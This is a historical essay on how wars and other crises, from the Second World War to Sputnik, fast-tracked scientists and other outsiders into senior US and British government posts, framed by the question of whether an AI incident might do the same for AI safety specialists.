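# Crises as Shortcuts to Senior Government Roles, from Wartime Science to AI

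## Why are senior government posts slow to reach, and what can a crisis change?

Senior officials in the United States and Britain usually reach their posts after decades of work inside government. In wars, financial crashes and epidemics, however, presidents and ministers have sometimes given large budgets and real authority to scientists, analysts and financiers who had spent little or no time in public service. These outsiders entered government without first rising through its grades, as permanent officials normally do. Their history bears on whether a serious incident involving artificial intelligence would bring AI safety specialists (people whose main expertise is preventing severe harm from advanced AI) into senior roles. A senior role is a post whose holder decides policy, controls a budget or programme, or directly advises a head of government or minister.

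### The American ladder

Most white-collar federal employees are on the General Schedule, a pay scale of 15 grades, GS-1 to GS-15. A new graduate typically starts at GS-5 or GS-7, and someone with a doctorate at about GS-11. The rules have long required a year's service at one grade before promotion to the next, so in principle a graduate could reach GS-15 in seven or eight years. Few rise that quickly, because promotion to the upper grades requires a vacancy and usually winning a competition for it.

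The slowness began as a safeguard against favoritism. Before the Pendleton Act of 1883, federal jobs went largely to people who were politically loyal or well connected. The act created what is now called the competitive service, in which agencies advertise posts and compare applicants' qualifications. About 1.2 million people held such posts in September 2024, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Federal Hiring Process for Positions in the Competitive Civil Service* (2025).

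The Senior Executive Service, a corps of managers that Congress created in 1978, sits above GS-15. It had 6,647 members in April 2026, according to the Congressional Research Service's *The Senior Executive Service* (2026). A board at the agency reviews candidates for career positions, and then a board run by the Office of Personnel Management (OPM), the government's central personnel agency, reviews the agency's choice. In the Partnership for Public Service's *Senior Executive Service Trends Over 25 Years*, whose figures end in 2022, a majority of career members were in their fifties and another 26.6% were over 60. At least 27% had served for 25 years or more. Only about 200 people a year, including officials from other agencies, joined the career ranks from outside the hiring agency, in a service of some 8,000.

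A president can make more than 4,000 political appointments, far more than the leaders of other advanced democracies. Agency heads and their principal deputies need Senate confirmation, which has commonly taken months in recent administrations, although since autumn 2025 the Senate has confirmed many lower-ranking nominees in batches. Other appointees need no confirmation. The Partnership for Public Service's *The Politicization of Federal Leadership* counts among them 770 non-career members of the Senior Executive Service and 1,835 holders of "Schedule C" posts, such as policy advisers and chiefs of staff, as of January 2026. The White House personnel office selects these appointees, with varying input from the agencies.

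Young people have reached senior posts mainly by this political path. About 4% of senior executives were under 40 in 2015, and most of those were non-career appointees, according to Government Executive's *How Old Is the Senior Executive Service?* (2015). The path has since widened. The Partnership for Public Service found that career membership of the Senior Executive Service fell from 8,127 at the end of the Biden administration to 5,837 in January 2026, and that political appointees now hold 11.7% of filled positions. The legal cap of 10% applies to allocated positions, the Partnership explains, so career vacancies allow political appointees a larger share of filled ones. An outsider's chances therefore depend a good deal on who is president, whether or not there is an emergency.

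Even an ordinary federal job takes time to fill. *Hey Siri, Hire a Federal Employee*, by OPM's chief information officer, Adam Starr, put the average at 87 days in August 2026, against a target of 80. Posts that involve classified material also require a security clearance, which requires a background investigation. According to the Performance Accountability Council's *Trusted Workforce 2.0 Quarterly Progress Report* (2026), the fastest 90% of high-risk cases, a category that includes Top Secret clearances, took 205 days from start to finish in the last quarter of 2025 and 148 days in the first quarter of 2026. The target is 75 days.

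Those figures leave out the slowest tenth of cases, which makes the system look faster than it is. ClearanceJobs reported that in mid-2026 employees of defence contractors waited an average of 243 days for a first Top Secret clearance when all cases were counted. The decision took 126 of those days, after the investigators had finished. The data are also unreliable. GAO, the congressional audit office, has noted that a 2023 inspector general's review found several intelligence agencies recording or reporting their clearance times inaccurately.

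Agencies can sometimes make a preliminary decision that lets an urgent hire start work while the investigation continues. For high-risk posts, these decisions took about 24 days in the latest quarter. Roughly 80% of people under vetting can start this way, according to the Performance Accountability Council's *Trusted Workforce 2.0 Quarterly Progress Report Supplemental Metrics* (2026), though only about half of agencies supplied data. Starting work does not automatically bring access to classified files. People who already hold a clearance have a head start. The Defense Department, now also called the Department of War, can accept an existing clearance from another part of the department in about two days.

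### The British ladder

Britain's civil service has a similar series of grades. Officials rise through the executive grades to Grades 7 and 6, and then to the Senior Civil Service, whose ranks run from deputy director to permanent secretary, the official head of a department. A 2010 statute requires selection on merit through fair and open competition, though the Civil Service Commission allows exceptions for short-term appointments and secondments from other employers. Departments advertise many senior jobs to outside applicants, so an experienced outsider can join near the top.

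Britain has far fewer political appointees than the United States. Ministers sit in Parliament and bring in a little over a hundred special advisers, who may not authorise spending or manage permanent officials. A prime minister can make an outsider a minister by giving them a seat in the House of Lords. This takes days and needs no confirmation vote, so a British prime minister can appoint an outsider faster than an American president can appoint a cabinet secretary.

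### Legal ways round the ladder

American law contains a number of devices for bringing people in quickly. They differ in how high they reach.

The best known is the special government employee, a category Congress created in 1962 so that experts could help the government without giving up their private careers. They may serve for no more than 130 days in a year, paid or unpaid. The status determines which ethics rules apply to them, but the agency still needs some legal power to appoint them. According to GAO's *DOGE* (2026), special government employees may not take bribes or work on matters that affect their own finances, but they face far fewer restrictions than regular staff on representing other people before the government. Most have had little power. Historically, more than 93% sat on advisory committees, boards and similar bodies, according to the Center on Budget and Policy Priorities'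 *Unprecedented Use of Special Government Employees Raises Serious Ethical Concerns*, which criticizes the broader use that began in 2025.

Direct hire speeds up ordinary recruitment. An agency must still publish the vacancy, but it can then take any qualified applicant, without ranking the candidates or giving preference to military veterans. OPM grants the power where there is a severe shortage of candidates or a critical need, and the Code of Federal Regulations' *Direct-Hire Authority* lists a "national emergency, threat, potential threat" among the circumstances that can create such a need. Of the available devices, direct hire has the legal test that fits an emergency most naturally, but the Code of Federal Regulations (2014) limits it to posts up to GS-15, just below the senior ranks.

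The excepted service covers posts outside the competitive system. Congress, the president or OPM can exempt a job because it is temporary or political, or because examinations are impractical. The White House has the most freedom. According to the Congressional Research Service's *Advising the President*, the president may hire staff there "without regard to any other provision of law" on federal employment, within limits on numbers and pay. This is probably the quickest legal route to a senior role for someone who already has the president's trust.

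Agencies have a rarely used power to make limited emergency appointments to the Senior Executive Service, for up to 18 months, to meet "a bona fide, unanticipated, urgent need". The appointee must meet the qualifications for the post but does not have to compete for it. Emergency and other limited-term appointees together may fill no more than 5% of all places in the service, which at its present size means a few hundred people across the government.

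Agencies can also borrow staff under the Intergovernmental Personnel Act of 1970 from universities, state and local governments and certain non-profit bodies, for two years at first and up to four in all. The lender can keep the person on its payroll while the agency reimburses some or all of the cost. Academics borrowed this way have run research programmes at the National Science Foundation, so people on loan can have authority over funding. Commercial companies cannot take part, which would rule out an employee of a private AI laboratory.

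A temporary organisation gives its head the most freedom to recruit. Under section 3161 of Title 5 of the U.S. Code, a statute or an executive order can set up a body for up to three years to carry out a specific project. Its head may appoint people "in such numbers and with such skills as are necessary", borrow staff from other agencies without paying for them, and accept volunteers, who are subject to the conflict-of-interest laws. Its executives' pay cannot exceed the Senior Executive Service maximum, which is $228,000 in 2026. The section covers only staffing, so any power the body has over other departments must come from the order or statute that created it, or from its head's standing with the president. The Department of Government Efficiency (DOGE), the cost-cutting initiative that President Trump launched in January 2025, included one such organisation.

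Last, the government can leave people in their current jobs and pay their employers under contract, as it did for most American research in the Second World War. A contract can provide money and influence within weeks. But procurement rules bar contractors from performing "inherently governmental" functions, which include setting policy and directing federal employees, so a contractor must become a government official before giving orders to other officials.

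### What an emergency changes

Nearly all of these devices exist in quiet times. A crisis changes how readily leaders use them, and it does so in four ways.

A crisis can create new organisations, whose posts have no incumbents and no deputies waiting for them. This opens fewer senior posts than it may appear, because a new agency often consists of old offices under a new name. The Department of Homeland Security, set up in late 2002, accounted for 9.2% of career senior executives by 2022, but many of its senior jobs came with the existing units it had absorbed from across the government.

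A crisis releases money, and someone has to decide quickly how to spend it. Control of a large new budget can turn a job with a modest title into a senior role.

A crisis relaxes hiring rules. Sometimes a law or regulation changes, but more often an official who would have insisted on the full procedure agrees to use an existing exception.

A crisis also creates an urgent need for scarce skills. A government that had no pressing use for specialists in bomb physics or vaccine manufacture suddenly cannot proceed without them, and their lack of seniority matters less. A mild version of this happened without an emergency at the end of December 2023. To staff an "AI talent surge" that President Biden had ordered, OPM authorised direct hire for certain AI jobs across the government, along with temporary excepted-service appointments, as Government Executive's *OPM authorizes hiring flexibilities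 for AI* (2024) reported. Direct hire stops at GS-15, so it could fill working-level jobs but not senior executive ones.

### Two theories of crisis and policy

Political scientist John Kingdon's *Agendas, Alternatives, and Public Policies* (1984), which drew on several years of interviews about American health and transport policy, describes three largely independent streams in policymaking. Problems come to officials' attention through statistics, complaints and disasters. Proposals circulate among specialists, who discard most of them as unworkable, unacceptable or too expensive. Politics moves with elections and the public mood. A policy window opens when people can join a pressing problem, a ready proposal and political will, making a large change possible for a short time. Kingdon called the people who do this policy entrepreneurs. They have often spent years promoting a solution before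 a suitable problem appears, because a window seldom stays open long enough to devise one from scratch.

In *After Disaster* (1997), Thomas Birkland defined a focusing event as a sudden, relatively rare event that causes harm or suggests greater harm to come, and that policymakers and the public learn about at virtually the same time. He compared earthquakes, hurricanes, oil spills and nuclear accidents, and found that severity alone did not determine what followed. An organised community of scientists and engineers could turn each earthquake into an argument for better preparation. No comparable community existed for hurricanes, and discussion after them tended to stay on relief.

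In both accounts, preparation helps, but the accounts explain changes in the agenda or in policy rather than who gets the jobs. A government can adopt a specialist's plan in full and then put a general, a career official or a party donor in charge of it. Kingdon's entrepreneurs succeed when their proposal passes, whether or not they ever hold office. Only the record of appointments can show whether a crisis promotes the people who prepared for it.

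### What people gain, and who gains it

That record is easy to misread because three different gains are all called influence. The first is a senior post, with the power to decide or to spend. The second is access as an adviser, through a committee seat, a consultancy or a minister who returns calls. An adviser may change a decision but cannot make one, and loses access when the official stops asking. Someone with a standing job advising a president or minister directly, however, does hold a senior role. The third gain, surely the most common, is a junior job in a growing agency. In June 2026, OPM had 3,529 candidates ready for agencies to hire, 1,829 of them in technology, according to Kupor (2026), in *Current OPM Cross-Government Hiring Actions*. A junior job may lead to a senior post in ten or fifteen years, but through the usual promotions.

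The entrants differ as much as the gains. A young newcomer is early in a career or new to policy, and offers skill and energy but not a reputation. An eminent outsider has already run a laboratory, a bank or a company, but is new to government and has skipped its lower ranks. A political loyalist owes the appointment mainly to the trust of the leader or party in power. The Partnership for Public Service, which wants fewer political appointments, cites research finding that programmes run by political appointees perform worse than those run by career managers, though it grants that many appointees bring expertise.

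One person can fit more than one of these descriptions, and the paperwork seldom shows which ones apply. The government can use the same type of excepted-service appointment to hire a Nobel laureate, a 25-year-old engineer or a campaign aide.

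## How did young scientists gain influence through the Second World War?

The men who persuaded President Roosevelt to mobilise American science in 1940 were older and already knew Washington. Their leader, the electrical engineer Vannevar Bush, was 50 and a former vice president of the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT). He ran the Carnegie Institution of Washington, a private research body, and chaired the National Advisory Committee for Aeronautics (NACA), a federal agency for research on flight. Younger scientists followed him, mostly through laboratories that his new organisation paid for. Some were running projects within months, and one was advising a cabinet secretary within two years.

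### From one page to a federal agency

Bush feared that the armed forces did not know what science could offer, and that scientists did not know what the forces needed. He discussed the problem with James Conant, the 47-year-old president of Harvard; Karl Compton, the 52-year-old president of MIT; and Frank Jewett, 60, who headed both Bell Telephone Laboratories and the National Academy of Sciences. The Academy could organise the work only if a government department asked it to, and it had to find its own working funds. Jewett compared it to "a doctor waiting for clients", according to the National Academy of Sciences' *The Academy in World War II*.

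The group copied NACA instead, which had civilian leaders, money from Congress and the power to sign research contracts. Bush had NACA's executive secretary draft a law to set up a similar committee for weapons.

Harry Hopkins, one of Roosevelt's closest aides, helped Bush get a meeting with the president on 12 June 1940, as German armies neared Paris. According to Wiesner's *Vannevar Bush* (1979), Bush's one-page proposal had four short paragraphs, and Roosevelt wrote "OK-FDR" on it within ten minutes. Roosevelt suggested an executive order, which would be quicker than an act of Congress, but the order was eventually issued on 27 June by the Council of National Defense, a group of six cabinet secretaries that he had revived in May. It created the National Defense Research Committee (NDRC), with Bush as chairman and money from the president's discretionary budget. These events closely fit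 Kingdon's idea of a policy window, because the proposal, the model for it and the people to run it were all ready when France fell.

Critics complained that a few scientists had bypassed the established channels to seize money and authority. Bush later agreed that it was "an end run, a grab", but argued that nothing else would have been fast enough.

The NDRC began with eight members: Bush, Conant, Compton and Jewett; Richard Tolman, a physicist from the California Institute of Technology (Caltech); the commissioner of patents; and one officer each from the Army and Navy. At their first meeting, on 2 July, they set up five divisions and decided to have universities and companies do the research rather than do it themselves.

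Gross and Sampat (2022) concluded in *The World War II Crisis Innovation Model* that the members of the National Defense Research Committee (NDRC) found their first recruits largely through personal networks. The committee's executive secretary, Irvin Stewart, had been running an Academy committee on which Bush, Conant and Jewett all sat. Bush's aide Carroll Wilson, who was about 30, had been Compton's assistant at MIT. The members also searched more widely. Jewett and Conant wrote to universities across the country to ask about their laboratories, staff and current research, and Wilson turned the replies into a directory that became known as the "bible". The directory helped the NDRC choose institutions, but scientists within them still tended to hire people they knew.

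The NDRC signed more than 200 contracts in its first year, but it left engineering development to the armed forces, where the work lagged, and it did not cover military medicine. On 28 June 1941 Roosevelt created the Office of Scientific Research and Development (OSRD), which absorbed the NDRC and added a medical committee. The OSRD could develop an invention almost to the point of mass production. Congress now provided the money, and Bush answered directly to the president.

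The new agency grew quickly. Gross and Sampat found that spending rose from $6.2 million in the NDRC's first year to $39.6 million in the second and $142.5 million in the third. In the 1944 appropriations bill, Congress gave Bush all the money he asked for, and OSRD received more than six other war agencies combined, according to The Harvard Crimson's *NDRC Led by Conant Formulates Research*. By the end, OSRD had spent over $536 million, or more than $9 billion in 2022 dollars, through more than 2,500 contracts. Yet it never had more than 850 full-time paid employees, or 1,500 people in all, and nearly everyone else worked for the contractors. By October 1941, before the United States entered the war, 78% of the country's leading physicists had already been involved in OSRD research.

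### What the contracts did for careers

Before 1940 the federal government had paid for little research outside its own laboratories, except in agriculture, so the NDRC had to invent a contract for it. Each contract stated a problem and a date for the final report, and left the method to the scientists. Contractors usually started work on a letter of intent, weeks or months before anyone signed the contract. The largest project was MIT's radar laboratory, named the Radiation Laboratory to disguise its purpose. It opened in November 1940 with about 20 scientists, several months before MIT and the government agreed on final terms.

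This arrangement let young physicists, nearly all of them men, skip the whole career ladder. They worked for universities, so they needed no civil service grade, and a laboratory director could put one in charge of a group as soon as he arrived. They could return to academic work afterward, because the universities survived the war and wanted their scientists back. OSRD's personnel office also dealt with draft deferments for its contractors' staff, which must have mattered a good deal to men in their twenties.

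Under these arrangements, a scientist's responsibilities could grow very large. Lee DuBridge, a physicist from the University of Rochester, became director of the Radiation Laboratory at 39 and eventually oversaw about 4,000 people. The laboratory was at MIT, which received 23% of OSRD's research money, nearly all of it for this laboratory. The laboratory's staff worked directly with manufacturers' engineers, and some went to bases and battlefronts to help the forces install and use radar. The Army and Navy still decided what equipment to buy and how to use it in combat.

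Gross and Sampat admire OSRD but are cautious about treating it as a model. In 1940 the federal government had almost no system for funding outside research, and OSRD could invent its rules as it went. The country now has several large funding agencies, nearly 300 active research universities and thousands of capable firms. OSRD also had an effectively unlimited budget and a public united by war, and its only customers were the American and Allied armed services. Responses to climate change or a pandemic have to suit millions of private users in many countries, amid much sharper political disagreement. Gross and Sampat add that much of OSRD's history comes from people who helped to run it and had their own policies to promote. Bush warned in 1945 against continuing wartime methods in peacetime.

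The first of these differences probably matters most for careers. In a new crisis, many more funding bodies would already exist, with experienced people running them, so newcomers would have fewer empty posts to fill.

### The people beneath the committee

Norman Ramsey had the most striking rise. He was 25 and had just moved to the University of Illinois when his former doctoral supervisor, Isidor Rabi, recruited him to the Radiation Laboratory in the autumn of 1940. Ramsey expected to take three months' leave but never went back, according to the National Academy of Sciences (2024). He became head of the group developing radar at a wavelength of 3 centimetres. In 1942 he went to Washington to advise the Secretary of War, Henry Stimson, on radar (American Philosophical Society, 2017). The American Institute of Physics gives his title as expert consultant. He held this senior role, advising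 a cabinet secretary directly, at 26 or 27, two years after finishing his doctorate. At 29 he was chief scientist on Tinian, the Pacific island from which American bombers carried the atomic bombs to Japan.

Jerome Wiesner had a master's degree and was chief engineer of the Library of Congress's recording laboratory before he joined the Radiation Laboratory in 1942, at about 27. He first worked on a radar for Navy night fighters, then took over the last stages of Project Cadillac, an airborne radar that gave early warning of approaching aircraft. According to *Jerome Bert Wiesner* (Smullin, 2000), this large and complicated project brought him into close contact with the Navy's highest commanders. By the end of the war, when he was about 30, he knew how to run a big engineering project and deal with admirals, experience that his job at the Library of Congress was unlikely to have given him.

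Herbert York's war was much more ordinary. He was 21 when he arrived at Ernest Lawrence's laboratory in Berkeley in May 1943. Lawrence, a Nobel laureate, was using powerful magnets to separate the type of uranium needed for a bomb. In early 1944 he sent York and about 60 others to Oak Ridge, Tennessee, where operators could not start the machines at the full-scale plant. York (2004) recalled in *Interview with Herbert Frank York, January 16, 2004* that the Berkeley team had them running within weeks.

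York stayed on to adjust the beams of uranium. He could make the product purer only by collecting less of it, and he did not know whether the bomb designers would prefer purity or quantity. He asked Lawrence, who came back from Los Alamos with a scrap of paper listing a few levels of purity and the amount of uranium a bomb would need at each. York drew a curve through the numbers and set the beams to match. The work took skill but gave him no authority over money or policy. It did earn him Lawrence's confidence, and at 30 he was setting up a second nuclear weapons laboratory for Lawrence at Livermore, California.

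Carroll Wilson, who had compiled the "bible", was the only one of the four at the centre of the organisation from the start. In March 1941 he went to London with Conant to arrange the exchange of military research with the British. At 36 he became the first general manager of the Atomic Energy Commission, the civilian agency that took over the bomb programme after the war.

All four were talented, but so were many others. Each of the four also had a patron close to the top. Rabi vouched for Ramsey, Lawrence for York, and Compton's former assistant naturally came to Bush's notice. Wiesner's most useful connection was Jerrold Zacharias, a physicist ten years older, who took him from the Radiation Laboratory to Los Alamos at the end of the war.

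Some young economists gained more formal power than any of these physicists. John Kenneth Galbraith was 32 when he took charge of federal price control in the spring of 1941, and a year later his office capped the prices of most consumer goods. His power to issue orders as a government official also made him an obvious target, and opposition from business and Congress forced him out in 1943. The physicists, who worked on secret projects for grateful commanders, faced no comparable opposition during the war.

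### Scientists and commanders in Britain

Britain had no single body like OSRD. *Scientists Against Time* (Baxter, 1968) describes a British research effort made up of many separate groups, which got much of their money through military channels. British scientists often gained influence by working inside the armed services.

R. V. Jones had been a government scientist since 1936, and moved into the Air Ministry's intelligence branch when war began, to work out what new weapons the Germans had. By June 1940 he had evidence from prisoners, captured papers and decoded messages that German bombers were finding their targets at night by following narrow radio beams. On 21 June, aged 28, he explained this to Winston Churchill and his senior air advisers. Some experts doubted that such beams could reach so far round the curve of the earth. Churchill supported Jones, an aircraft found the beams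 that night, and the British began to jam them. Jones was also lucky that Frederick Lindemann, who had taught him at Oxford, was Churchill's scientific adviser and had already told the prime minister about the beams.

Patrick Blackett, a physicist at Manchester, was 42 and well established when he began advising the Army's anti-aircraft command in August 1940. He had served as a naval officer in the First World War, which must have helped. He moved to the Royal Air Force's Coastal Command and then, in 1942, to the Admiralty. His small groups included many younger scientists with no military background. They practised what came to be called operational research, using records of past operations to find better ways of fighting with existing equipment.

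One question Blackett's group studied was how large an Atlantic convoy should be. The Admiralty preferred about 40 merchant ships and allowed no more than 60, because bigger convoys seemed to be bigger targets for German submarines. The group compared past convoys of fewer than 40 ships with larger ones. The smaller convoys had averaged 32 ships and lost 2.5% of them, or about 0.8 of a ship per crossing. The larger ones had averaged 54 ships and lost 1.1%, or about 0.6 of a ship, so they had lost no more ships per crossing even though they contained many more.

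This might have been chance, so the group looked for a reason. They found that a submarine was about as likely to find a small convoy as a large one. Its chance of getting past the escorts depended on how closely the escorts were spaced around the convoy's edge. Once through, it sank roughly the same number of ships whatever the convoy's size, because even a small convoy had more than enough targets.

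Suppose that 80 merchant ships cross in two convoys of 40, each with six escorts. If they sail as one convoy in the same formation, it covers twice the area of each smaller convoy, but its perimeter is only about 1.4 times as long (the square root of two). Nine escorts can guard that perimeter as closely as six guarded each of the smaller ones. The submarines have one convoy to find instead of two, so the expected losses fall by half, and the Navy has three warships to spare.

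In 1943, the Admiralty took scientists' advice and allowed larger convoys. Commanders came to value such advice, probably because the evidence came from their own records, the change required no new ships or weapons, and they could soon check whether it had worked. The scientists did not have to know more about the sea than the admirals. But the admirals still made the decision, and took some months to do so.

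### From wartime friends to Cold War advisers

Most of the American physicists went back to universities in 1945 and 1946, but they kept their military contacts. Galison (1988) observes in *Physics Between War and Peace* that university physicists could now negotiate directly with senior officers for new machines. MIT turned part of the Radiation Laboratory into a permanent research centre and hired several of its best people, including Wiesner and Zacharias.

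The Soviet Union tested an atomic bomb in August 1949, North Korea invaded the South in June 1950, and within two years Congress had quadrupled the defence budget. The government wanted ideas from scientists who did not want to leave their universities, so it turned to summer studies, in which a few dozen people with security clearances spent two or three months on one large military problem. At least ten major studies took place between 1948 and 1957. Holbrow (2006), in *Scientists, security, and lessons from the cold war*, found that most participants had worked together during the war, either on radar at MIT or on the bomb at Los Alamos.

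Zacharias was the leading organiser of the summer studies. He had come to the Radiation Laboratory in 1940 with Rabi, his mentor, and was deputy director of the first one, Project Lexington, in 1948. The Air Force and the Atomic Energy Commission asked whether a nuclear-powered aircraft was technically feasible, and Project Lexington found that it was. The Air Force pursued the idea until 1961 without ever flying an aircraft on nuclear power. The project's director had not let anyone discuss whether such an aircraft was a good idea, or whether something else would do the job better. Zacharias concluded that the people on a study had to be free to choose a better question than the one they were given.

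In 1950 the Navy asked him to lead Project Hartwell, on defence against submarines. He persuaded the chief of naval operations, the Navy's senior officer, to widen the subject to the security of all overseas transport. Then he assembled a group of leading scientists and engineers and let them organise their own work. One of them later said they would have thrown him out if he had tried to dictate it, because "we were his contemporaries."

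The group proposed listening devices on the ocean floor, which could track submarines at great distances through a deep layer of water that carries sound unusually well. It also recommended nuclear depth charges, faster merchant ships and harbours that could load and unload more quickly. According to Holbrow, the Navy adopted all the recommendations. It built the listening network, known as SOSUS, and began work on a new class of fast cargo ships. The Navy was enthusiastic partly because it wanted a bigger part in the country's defence after the government cancelled its large aircraft carrier in 1949 and left nuclear bombing to the Air Force.

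The Air Force was a more reluctant sponsor of Project Charles, in 1951. To get MIT's help with air defence, it had to let the scientists consider the subject more broadly than it wished. Wheeler Loomis, a physicist from the University of Illinois, directed the study, with Zacharias as his deputy. They proposed a permanent laboratory to develop a radar shield against Soviet bombers, with a high-speed digital computer to combine the radar signals as they arrived. The Air Force and MIT set up the Lincoln Laboratory that year. No existing computer was fast or reliable enough, so the Air Force paid to develop MIT's experimental Whirlwind computer. That work produced magnetic-core memory, which became standard in computers for the next two decades.

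Air Force leaders were glad to have the laboratory, but they did not want the huge defensive network that was supposed to follow. They believed most Soviet bombers would get through any defence, and they wanted the money spent on American bombers. In 1952 Zacharias led another study, which proposed a chain of radar stations across the Arctic, and this time the scientists prevailed. President Truman approved the first stations on 31 December, three weeks before he left office. By July 1957, 25 men had died building the Distant Early Warning Line, which had 58 stations along 3,000 miles.

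The government sometimes rejected the scientists' advice. Project Vista, which Caltech ran for the Air Force in 1951, recommended small nuclear weapons that the Army could use to defend Europe. The Air Force saw this as a threat to its own supply of uranium and plutonium and refused to accept the report. Officials destroyed the copies or sent them to the Pentagon, where they disappeared. Because the work was secret, the scientists could not appeal to the public or even discuss their proposals with anyone outside the project.

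Wiesner, who was 35 in the summer of Hartwell, took part in many of the studies, including work on antisubmarine warfare and the Arctic radar line, and learned a great deal from them. Smullin thinks the studies moved Wiesner and his colleagues from technical questions into policy. In 1954 Wiesner led the group on overseas military communications for a panel that reported to President Eisenhower. By then he had done twelve years of military work, almost all of it as an employee of MIT.

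## What did Sputnik open to scientists?

The Soviet Union launched the first artificial satellite, the 84-kilogram Sputnik, on 4 October 1957. A country with a rocket powerful enough to do this might soon be able to hit American cities with nuclear missiles. Over the next twelve months President Eisenhower appointed a full-time science adviser, gave scientists a committee in the White House, and set up two research agencies: ARPA for advanced defence projects and NASA for space. These changes created some powerful posts, but most of the scientists involved had already been advising the government for years. For example, the new White House committee had the same leader as the panel for which Wiesner had studied military communications in 1954.

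### The advisers Eisenhower already had

President Truman set up a Science Advisory Committee in 1951 but never asked for its advice, and its members came close to resigning together, as Rigden recounted in *Eisenhower, scientists, and Sputnik* (2007). Eisenhower took more interest, and in March 1954 he told the committee that he feared a surprise nuclear attack and asked what technology could do about it. This led to the Technological Capabilities Panel, under James Killian, the president of MIT. Killian was not a scientist, but he had managed scientists since the war. He recruited 42 scientists and engineers, who held 307 meetings between September 1954 and February 1955, according to MIT AeroAstro.

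The panel recommended building missiles for use on land and in submarines, protecting bomber bases better, and spying on the Soviet Union from very high altitude. By July 1956 the U-2 spy plane was flying over Soviet territory. Bridger (2011), in *Scientists and the Ethics of Cold War Weapons Research*, notes that Eisenhower relied more on scientists from then on because he saw them as honest brokers in the armed services' quarrels over weapons. Killian told congressional hearings in 1954 and 1956 that the services neglected basic research and were badly organised to develop complicated weapons. He and his colleagues therefore had a programme ready well before Sputnik.

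Scientists could not always get their advice adopted. Early in 1957 the defence secretary, Charles Wilson, cut support for basic research by 10%. Rabi, by then chairman of the Science Advisory Committee, had known Eisenhower since the general was president of Columbia University. He took his complaint to the White House, where Eisenhower was sympathetic but did nothing.

### Into the White House

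On 15 October 1957, eleven days after Sputnik's launch, Eisenhower met the committee. Rabi urged him to appoint a science adviser, and Killian suggested a committee to support the adviser. Eisenhower agreed to both. On 7 November he announced that Killian, who was 53, would take the job. Later that month he moved the existing committee into the White House, enlarged it and renamed it the President's Science Advisory Committee (PSAC). The physicist Hans Bethe, who was at the October meeting, remembered it as the point when the committee became a presidential one.

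Killian had full access to the plans of the Defense Department, the Atomic Energy Commission and the CIA, and was invited to National Security Council meetings, but he could not give orders to any of them. Eisenhower left him to organise and staff the committee, whose members could keep their university or company jobs and serve part-time. They shared a small professional staff with Killian, according to the Eisenhower Library.

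The American Institute of Physics' *United States. President's Science Advisory Committee* lists 17 people who became members in 1957. Ten of them had attended the October meeting, and an eleventh, the physicist Robert Bacher, had sat on the old committee until 1956. At least eight had worked at the Radiation Laboratory or on the atomic bomb during the war. Their average age was about 50, and only one, Herbert York, was under 40. Wang accurately writes in *Engineering a New Space* that Eisenhower "reassigned a group of science consultants". Sputnik brought people the government already knew closer to the president.

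The committee could move fast when a proposal interested it. On 10 January 1958 Nicholas Christofilos, a physicist who had once worked for an elevator business in Greece, wrote a paper on using nuclear explosions to fill the earth's magnetic field with fast electrons. These electrons might damage missiles or disrupt radio. The President's Science Advisory Committee (1959) recorded that it suggested a study and that scientists in California were working on one by 10 February. The United States tested the idea that August and September by exploding three nuclear weapons high above the South Atlantic.

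The committee was less successful at stopping a weapon that an armed service already had. In 1958 its missile panel, under the chemist George Kistiakowsky, recommended cancelling Jupiter, an Army missile much like the Air Force's Thor. The government kept both, and later deployed Jupiter in Italy and Turkey. Another panel advised against large-scale production of Zeus, a system for shooting down missiles, and Eisenhower agreed.

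### The test ban

The committee's influence is easiest to judge from its work on a nuclear test ban. Eisenhower was interested in a ban before Sputnik, but most of the scientists he heard from opposed it. Lewis Strauss, the financier who chaired the Atomic Energy Commission, brought the physicists Edward Teller and Ernest Lawrence to see him, and Teller told him that stopping tests would be "a crime against humanity". The historian Benjamin Greene, whose work Bridger discusses, argues that Strauss and Teller misled Eisenhower into thinking that scientists generally agreed with them.

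Killian asked Bethe to lead a panel on whether the United States could detect Soviet tests, which country had the better weapons, and how a test ban would affect the American weapons laboratories. The panel reported to the National Security Council in March 1958. PSAC then recommended, with one dissenting vote, that the country should in principle stop testing and that it should discuss monitoring with the Soviet Union. Killian, Rabi and Bethe argued to the president that a ban would help the United States militarily by preserving the American lead in weapons.

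On 30 October 1958 the United States carried out its last nuclear test before a temporary halt, and negotiations began in Geneva the next day. PSAC deserves some of the credit for the halt, but other pressures contributed. Radioactive fallout had caused protests at home and at the United Nations, and the secretary of state, John Foster Dulles, saw diplomatic advantages in a pause. Even Teller proposed a limited moratorium in July, because he feared that Eisenhower would otherwise accept a complete ban.

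Historians also disagree about how much the administration wanted a treaty. Martha Smith-Norris, another historian whom Bridger discusses, argues that the administration did not seriously seek one in the late 1950s, and that Eisenhower took no firm stand until his last year in office. The talks broke down after the Soviet Union shot down a U-2 in May 1960. The treaty that President Kennedy signed in 1963, when Wiesner was his science adviser, still allowed underground tests.

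PSAC's main achievement was probably to show Eisenhower that Teller and Lawrence did not speak for most scientists. This made it easier for him to pursue a treaty, which he was already inclined to do. The committee could not overcome the other obstacles to a treaty, and its members had no authority to negotiate one.

### ARPA and NASA

ARPA, the Advanced Research Projects Agency, had more direct power. Neil McElroy, who became defence secretary five days after Sputnik, had run the soap company Procter & Gamble and was new to government. Lawrence and the head of the chemical company Monsanto urged him to create a strong research agency that would report to him. Killian encouraged the idea but later said that nobody in the White House had come up with it.

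The armed services fought ARPA because an agency that developed future weapons could take their money and influence which service got to use them. While McElroy was in Europe that December, the Air Force set up its own space directorate, but he then made the Air Force withdraw it. General Bernard Schriever, who ran the Air Force's missile programme, told senators that ARPA would be "a very great mistake". Eisenhower publicly supported McElroy in January, and ARPA opened on 7 February 1958. It could direct any research project the defence secretary assigned it and sign its own contracts, though it usually had the services handle the paperwork. Its budget for the first full year was about half a billion dollars.

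McElroy chose an acquaintance from business, Roy Johnson, as director. Johnson, a 52-year-old vice president of General Electric with no technical training, gave up a salary of $158,000 for one of $18,000. Killian's group had wanted a scientist and was unhappy with the choice. Scientists had argued for years for a bigger civilian role in military research, but a businessman got the top job at the powerful new agency and an admiral became his deputy. Kingdon's theory explains why the proposal for the agency succeeded, but it would not have predicted who ran it.

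Johnson began with no staff, and federal salaries were too low to attract the people he wanted. ARPA therefore found staff through the Institute for Defense Analyses (IDA), a non-profit contractor that Killian and others had helped to set up in 1956. IDA hired engineers and scientists from companies such as Lockheed and Raytheon, paid them more than the government could, and placed them in ARPA's offices for a year or two. Eight were at work by 1 May, and there were soon about 25.

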